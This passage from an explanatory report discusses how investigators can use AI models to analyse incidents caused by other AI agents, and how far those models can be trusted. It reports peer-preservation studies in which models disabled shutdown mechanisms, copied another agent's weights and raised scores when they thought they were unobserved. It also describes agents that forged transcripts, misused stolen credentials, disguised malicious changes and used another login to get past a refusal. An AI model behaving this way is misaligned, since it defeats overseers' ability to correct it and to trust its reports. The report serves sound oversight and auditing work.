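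*Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which no grader scores its own work. It also cites earlier research in which graders favored models that behaved like them, regardless of who made them. A model from another developer could therefore share a bias, so choosing one does not guarantee a neutral reader.

These experiments make some favoritism toward relatives plausible, but the family effects measured in the feedback study were small and went in both directions. No model in these studies had to decide whether its sibling had knowingly broken into a real company. A bias of three percentage points would hardly change a count of 700 attackers, but it could matter more in a close decision about whether an agent intended to deceive someone.

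### Whether a model would shield another

A model might also protect another deliberately. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models on tasks where following instructions would lead to the shutdown of a second AI agent. In one scenario, the model had to score 20 pieces of the other agent's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it had to free server space by deleting files that included the other agent's weights. Nobody told the models to protect the agent, but all eight sometimes did. They did so more often, in up to 99 percent of trials, when the records described the agent as a cooperative colleague.

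Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown mechanism in up to 95 percent of trials and copied the other agent's weights to another server in up to 97 percent, according to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026). Raising the other agent's scores is more relevant to an investigation, because an investigating model could similarly describe misconduct too mildly. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models altered the scores only when they thought they were unobserved. An investigator who saw only the supervised work would overestimate such a model's honesty.

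Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 instead sometimes refused to do the task, occasionally because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal would delay an investigation, but the investigator would at least know about it.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the models and found the same general pattern in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results from those they had published when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original setup. Google may have changed the model. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in an investigation months later.

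In the replication, researchers also tested whether models were more loyal to other AIs than to people. They replaced the agent facing shutdown with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI agent did not differ significantly. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm a colleague, human or AI, which gives little reason to suspect a special loyalty to siblings. The original scenarios varied how well the two agents had worked together, and the published results do not show that models protect relatives more than strangers.

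This makes the problem easier to limit. An investigator need not tell the model that its report may lead to a shutdown, or describe the examined agent as its colleague. But the model may still pick up such cues from the evidence. In the transcripts from OpenAI, agents often called each other peers and gave up their own chances of success to help the group.

### What happened with GPT-5.6 Sol

About 5 percent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on Sol, which Wijk and colleagues also used for most of their analysis. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, whether that agent ran on Sol or on the research model.

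In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it "CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine software test. The investigators considered Sol's account substantially misleading because it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

They asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and it was even more lenient. It suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because the agent under review had got approval from the message board and might have believed it also had the repository owner's permission. The board's members were other agents taking part in the attack. An investigator who asks another copy of the same model for a second opinion may get a stronger version of the same excuse.

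Some of Sol's charitable readings may have been correct. One agent looked for a "less suspicious" way to load code, and an analysis agent said this meant less suspicious to an automated filter, not to a person. This is plausible, since the agents spent much of their time trying to get past automated checks. The investigators would have needed to read the surrounding text themselves to know.

Sol's habit might have come from reading the agents' chains of thought rather than from its relationship to the agents. Any model that reads an agent's chain of thought from start to finish reads a long argument for what the agent did. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator could have Sol read comparable transcripts from another developer's agents, and have that developer's model read OpenAI's. The investigators could not easily have done this in six days at OpenAI.

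Wijk and colleagues also worried that Sol might overstate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Such an error would make the incident look worse, so Sol's bias would not always have helped OpenAI.

#### Whether Sol was honest

The investigators did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. They were particularly concerned because Sol agents had cooperated extensively in activity that they knew was out of bounds, and because reading hundreds of transcripts about agents working together against the rules might have made an analysis agent more likely to do the same.

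The agents also have a poor record of reporting each other. Only three to six of the agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did so. But one of them dismissed the idea because its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. An analysis agent's task is to report what it finds, so it would have to disobey its instructions to stay silent, which is a bigger step than ignoring a problem outside its task.

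Sol's work also produced a lot of damaging evidence, including the altered transcripts and the count of agents in the attack. This makes a wholesale cover-up unlikely, but it does not rule out selective omissions, because a model could report hundreds of obvious offenses and leave out a worse one.

Khullar and colleagues point out that models with no plan to deceive can still fail in ways that resemble collusion. If Sol described a deceptive act too mildly, an investigator could not tell from that alone whether Sol had lied, but the effect on the report would be the same either way.

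### Whether people would notice

Wijk and colleagues noticed the misleading account of the malicious change, so people can catch some of these errors. But they could check only part of Sol's analysis, and they published several episodes without anyone having read enough of the transcript to confirm what happened.

Checking passages at random can catch a common distortion. If a model misdescribed 5 percent of passages, a person who checked 60 random ones would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Showing that the model was especially lenient toward its relatives would take much more work. Suppose it misdescribed 10 percent of its relatives' passages and 5 percent of other models'. A person would need to check about 435 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes a passage, those 870 checks would take 145 hours.

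Random checks will rarely catch a single important omission. If one passage in 10,000 would change the conclusion, a random sample of 60 passages has a 0.6 percent chance of including it.

People are most likely to miss a distortion when the model reports finding nothing. When Sol reported that an agent had altered a particular entry, a person could look at the entry. But Sol also found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to avoid detection by humans. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the company's dedicated monitoring had found nothing notable at that point. Their agreement adds some support, although OpenAI had a stake in the answer. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol could have misled them on this question.

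Investigators have much less reason to exclude a sibling when an incident's record is small enough for people to check. A few people could read all 1,881 actions in the published Mythos 5 transcript, for example, and outsiders can check any passage that they think Anthropic or its models misread.

### The case for using a sibling

A sibling is sometimes the only capable model that a developer will give access to its restricted evidence. If investigators reject it without a replacement, most of a large record may go unread, and failing to read a transcript can mislead them as badly as relying on a biased summary. Wijk and colleagues would not have learned about the altered transcripts without Sol's reading.

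A sibling may also understand the examined model's shorthand better. The founder of the main message board first asked for help because its bug had "no consumer", meaning no other part of the program used the bug's output. The message contained almost no explanation, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

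Nobody has tested whether Sol interpreted these messages better than an unrelated model would have. Familiarity did not prevent the investigators from misreading "PHASEONE" on their first two visits, and Sol's reports often remained hard to understand. A model that fills gaps easily may fill them with its own assumptions. Investigators should test whether Sol has an advantage before relying on it, which is easy to do with messages whose meaning later events made clear.

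Successors are better candidates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were franker about biased reasoning than the model that caused the worst of Anthropic's incidents. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its newest models look better than its old ones. A successor may also have read public accounts of the incident during training, and might repeat their conclusions instead of reaching its own. Neither problem rules out a successor, and an outside investigator could test one on an incident that nobody has described publicly.

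Investigators can restart the examined model with edited evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and observe what it does without having to trust its explanation. No related model can take its place in this test. An investigation can therefore use the examined model as a subject while having something else judge it.

### What to give a sibling, and what to withhold

A sibling can safely do work that a person or a program can check with reasonable effort. It can decode messages, extract commands and addresses, match messages to the actions that produced them, and put events in order. It can also search for misconduct, and investigators can generally accept a damaging finding once they have read the passage it is based on. It can suggest motives too, for people to test.

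It should not be the only reader when investigators decide:

- whether the examined model knew that its target was real or that it lacked permission
- what its main motive was
- whether it meant to deceive people
- how serious each episode was, if those ratings determine which passages people read
- whether a type of misconduct was absent from the records

A sibling's finding that clears the examined model needs more support than one that counts against it, because a sibling's most likely bias is leniency. People should read the relevant passages themselves if there are few enough, and otherwise use another model as well. The same caution applies to a fresh copy, and to a version with fewer safeguards until someone has tested it separately.

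A sibling model may be the only reader investigators have for a large record. They can still publish its judgments about motive if they say which model made them, how much of the record a person read, and what the model was told about the purpose of the work. They should also publish the most ambiguous passages where the developer allows it, so that others can dispute the model's interpretation.

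## Using more than one model and checking the findings

A second model helps only when it catches something the first one missed. Two models that miss the same things would produce matching reports, and an investigator might take the agreement as confirmation.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose each of two models misses 20 percent of the key events in a log. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the events. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

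P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of events that each model misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when one model's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 when both always miss the same events. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

| Correlation (ρ) | Key events that both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
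|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

These figures assume that the investigator follows up anything either model flags, which also produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless entries, the two together could flag up to 10 percent. Following up only what both models flag would reduce false alarms, but at a correlation of 0.5 the investigator would miss 28 percent of the key events, more than with one model alone.

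Correlated misses can also make a search look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and an investigator could do the same with two models' findings. Suppose a log contains 100 key events, each model finds 80, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The models then have 72 findings in common, and the ecologists' formula gives 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 events in total. Together the models have found 88, so they appear to have missed only one event when they have missed 12.

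Two models with different training can still miss the same things because they have the same instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, points out that however many models are in a group, they still judge work against a specification that they did not write and cannot question. A rival's model with the same instructions might also have overlooked the altered transcripts that the deception sweep at OpenAI missed.

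### How much models' mistakes overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. Across all pairs of models, the average correlation between errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

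effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models (k = 9), this gives 2.18. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Unanimous answers from nine independent models of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, barely higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. In the example above, replacing the second model with one from another developer would reduce the events that both miss from about 11 percent to about 10 percent. The specific pair mattered much more, with correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.60, which would put the shared misses between 6.6 and 13.6 percent. The highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

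Some of the overlap may reflect reasonable disagreement with the human majority, since many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the readers agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked their wrong answers at random. This matters because an investigator who gets two different wrong answers at least knows that something needs checking. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two best models available may therefore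 be a poor pair for checking each other's findings.

Later work also gives little support to choosing by developer alone. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two models trained from the same base with different random seeds, and an average of 0.24 between different models. This is a reason to avoid pairing very closely related models, but the paper found no consistent benefit from mixing model families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It measured errors as distances from the truth, so the 0.77 can't be used in the formula for missed events, but it shows that models' errors can overlap much more on some tasks.

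In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the first judge than one from the same family did. The benefit came from pairing a model reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for the pair whose errors were least similar and by 3 for the pair whose errors were most similar, though the study compared only six arrangements.

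Choosing models for their measured differences seems to help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On a graduate-level science test, for example, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.3 for the other groups. They also left more questions without a majority answer on the hardest benchmark. An investigator may prefer that to a confident shared mistake, because a disagreement gives a person a reason to look further.

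None of these studies used incident logs, and most of the models they name are older than those in the 2026 investigations. Another developer's model is still worth using because it has no stake in the examined model's reputation. But the investigator should measure how much the second model's misses overlap with the first's, and measure again after either model is updated.

### Checks and what they detect

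Investigators need other checks as well, since even a good pair of models will share some mistakes.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads a random sample of the raw records | Common errors, including events that no model listed | Rare events | METR and Redwood read some random passages but published no error rate |
| The investigator plants known events | How often the model misses events of that kind | Misses of other kinds | A proposal; Anthropic's second scan did something weaker by finding four known incidents again |
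| A model reviews the actions without the examined model's explanations | Conclusions that rest on those explanations | Harm that only the explanations mention | Anthropic tested it |
| The investigator reruns the work with altered instructions | Conclusions that depend on wording | Errors that persist under any wording | Anthropic tested it on the examined models; METR and Redwood compared loose and strict criteria |
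| A person or program traces each claim to a record | Invented or exaggerated claims | Omissions and forged records | METR and Redwood traced a sample of messages; tracing every claim is a proposal |

The random sample has to come from the raw records, because passages that a model has already flagged cannot show what it missed.

The most direct way to measure how many events the model misses is for the investigator to plant invented ones in a test copy of the log, while someone who is not running the model keeps the list. If the model finds 40 out of 50, its true detection rate for such events is probably between 66 and 90 percent. The planted events should vary in difficulty, and some should use the disguises that the real agent used. This check covers only the kinds of events the investigator thinks of. Planting a few altered transcripts would probably have exposed the gap in the deception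 sweep at OpenAI, but the investigators would first have had to suspect that agents were altering transcripts.

An investigator cannot tell in advance whether a monitor will work better with or without the examined model's explanations. Removing them helped Anthropic's monitor with the Claude Mythos 5 incident but hurt it with the incident involving the internal research model. With Claude Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half the actions during the attack even when it could see the reasoning.

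Changing the instructions can test either model. Rewording the investigating model's prompt shows whether a finding is fragile, but it does not replace a second model. When Kohli reworded the prompt, the correlation between models barely changed, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Rerunning the examined model with altered instructions can help establish why it acted. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This suggests that the model's recent activity could outweigh an instruction, which would be hard to establish from its explanations. In longer reruns, though,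 another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses, and real responses might have led to different behavior.

To trace the claims in a model's report, investigators can use a program to check that each quotation appears in the entry the model cited. A person then has to decide whether the entry supports the claim, because a model can quote a record accurately and still misdescribe it. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages to test whether their records were complete. Investigators could similarly trace a sample of the report's claims to test whether the report is accurate.

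### An invented case at a hospital

A hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments. One Monday, staff find gaps in the schedule. The agent's logs cover ten weeks and hold about 900,000 entries, many with patients' names, dates of birth and reasons for visiting. The company that developed the agent's model keeps the model's chain of thought. The hospital hires an outside investigator.

The first step needs no AI model. A program compares Friday's backup with Monday's schedule and finds 412 missing appointments. Staff start phoning the patients. The investigator then uses three models to work out which appointments the agent deleted, whether it had deleted others before, and why it deleted them.

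| Model | Task | What it may see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on the hospital's machines | Search all the logs, say who made each deletion, and help prepare a copy without patient details | All the hospital's records | Anything on the internet |
| A rival developer's hosted model | Repeat the search and say who made each deletion | The agent's actions and their results, from the copy | Patient details, the agent's reasoning, the developer's name and the first model's findings |
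| The developer's model, on the developer's machines | Explain unclear passages and suggest why the agent acted | The copy and the agent's chain of thought | The other models' findings, and any patient details the developer does not already hold |

In the copy, each patient has the same label throughout, such as "patient 212", and the list that links labels to patients never leaves the building. All dates move by the same number of days, which preserves the order of events and the gaps between them. Broad categories replace the reasons for visits, because a rare treatment can identify a patient even without a name. A person checks a sample of the copy, and the hospital's lawyers decide whether the copy may leave the building.

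Before the real search, the investigator plants 50 invented deletions in a test copy of the logs. The open-weight model and the rival's model each miss ten, including five that both miss. The formula gives a correlation of (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. Together the models miss 10 percent of the planted events, but with only 50 events the true rate could be as high as 22 percent. The investigator therefore also has a person read a random sample of the raw logs.

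The models disagree about 15 of the 412 missing appointments. The open-weight model attributes 371 deletions to the agent and these 15 to a receptionist, whose login appears in the log. The rival's model attributes all 386 to the agent, because the 15 follow the same rapid pattern as the rest. The developer's model also attributes the 15 to the receptionist when the investigator asks about them.

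A majority vote of the models would blame the receptionist, but the investigator ruled out voting before the search. Instead, a person who does not know which model gave which answer looks for a record that the agent could not have written. The hospital's login server shows that 11 of the deletions came from the agent's machine while the receptionist was off duty. The receptionist was at work for the other four and has notes of the patients' calls. The agent therefore deleted 382 appointments, 11 of them with someone else's login.

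The second disagreement is harder to settle. The agent tried to delete an appointment with its own login, the system refused, and the agent then used the receptionist's login. The rival's model concludes that the agent knowingly got around a limit, while the developer's model, which has read the chain of thought, concludes that the agent mistook the refusal for a software fault.

The logs show that the system refused and that the agent switched logins, but not what the agent understood. So the developer restarts the agent just before the switch, in a test system with invented patients, while the investigator watches. In 20 runs the agent receives the original error message, and in another 20 a message stating that it may not delete appointments. If it switches logins about equally often in both, a misunderstanding is a poor explanation. If it almost stops switching when the message is clear,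 the developer's account becomes more plausible. The investigator reports the refusal and the switch as facts, and the test result and both models' interpretations separately.

### What to keep for a court or regulator

If the hospital sues the developer, it may want to use the models' findings as evidence. American federal courts have no evidence rule specifically for AI output, but Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, applies when a witness uses AI to reach an expert opinion. The investigator could testify under that rule, and would have to show that the methods were reliable.

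The rules are less clear when someone presents AI output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would require that output to meet the same standard. A revised draft, published in May in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. It would also require notice to the other side. Some commenters on an earlier draft thought it was too soon for such a rule, while others said AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials without experts.

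The committee did not recommend adopting the draft. In June, the committee above it sent the rule back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

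The draft's explanatory note is still the best available guide to what a judge might ask. It suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to the system. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find its method unproven, although validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this.

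Since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, the hospital's test with 50 planted deletions could matter more in court than the model's own account of its reasoning. Open-weight models also fare better under the note, because the other side can download the same one. A special version that a developer lends to one investigator, like the "rail-free" GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, would fare badly unless the developer also let the other side use it.

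A court or regulator would need to follow each finding from the original records to the person who approved it. The investigator should therefore keep the model versions, instructions, outputs and settings that someone else would need for a rerun, and also:

- who ran each model and when, and which filters were on
- the instructions that the investigator tried and abandoned
- the results of every check
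- each human decision, with the person's name, the date, the records they read and their reasons

At the hospital, the entry for the 11 disputed deletions would list all three models' answers, cite the login server and the staff schedule, and name the person who overruled two of the models. Without it, the developer's lawyers could point out that most of the models had blamed the receptionist, and the hospital would struggle to show why it had decided otherwise.

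The other side may also claim that the log is fake. The same committee has a working draft of a rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would first have to produce evidence of it, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition includes text, so it could cover a log entry that an AI agent had forged, as some agents did at OpenAI.

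In October, Canadian judges received non-binding guidelines on similar questions (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidelines apply existing principles, such as reliability and chain of custody (the record of who has held the evidence), and that a judge should not accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology to fake it exists. The hospital should therefore copy its logs and login records before any model reads them, and record the copies' cryptographic fingerprints so that it can later show that nobody has changed the copies.
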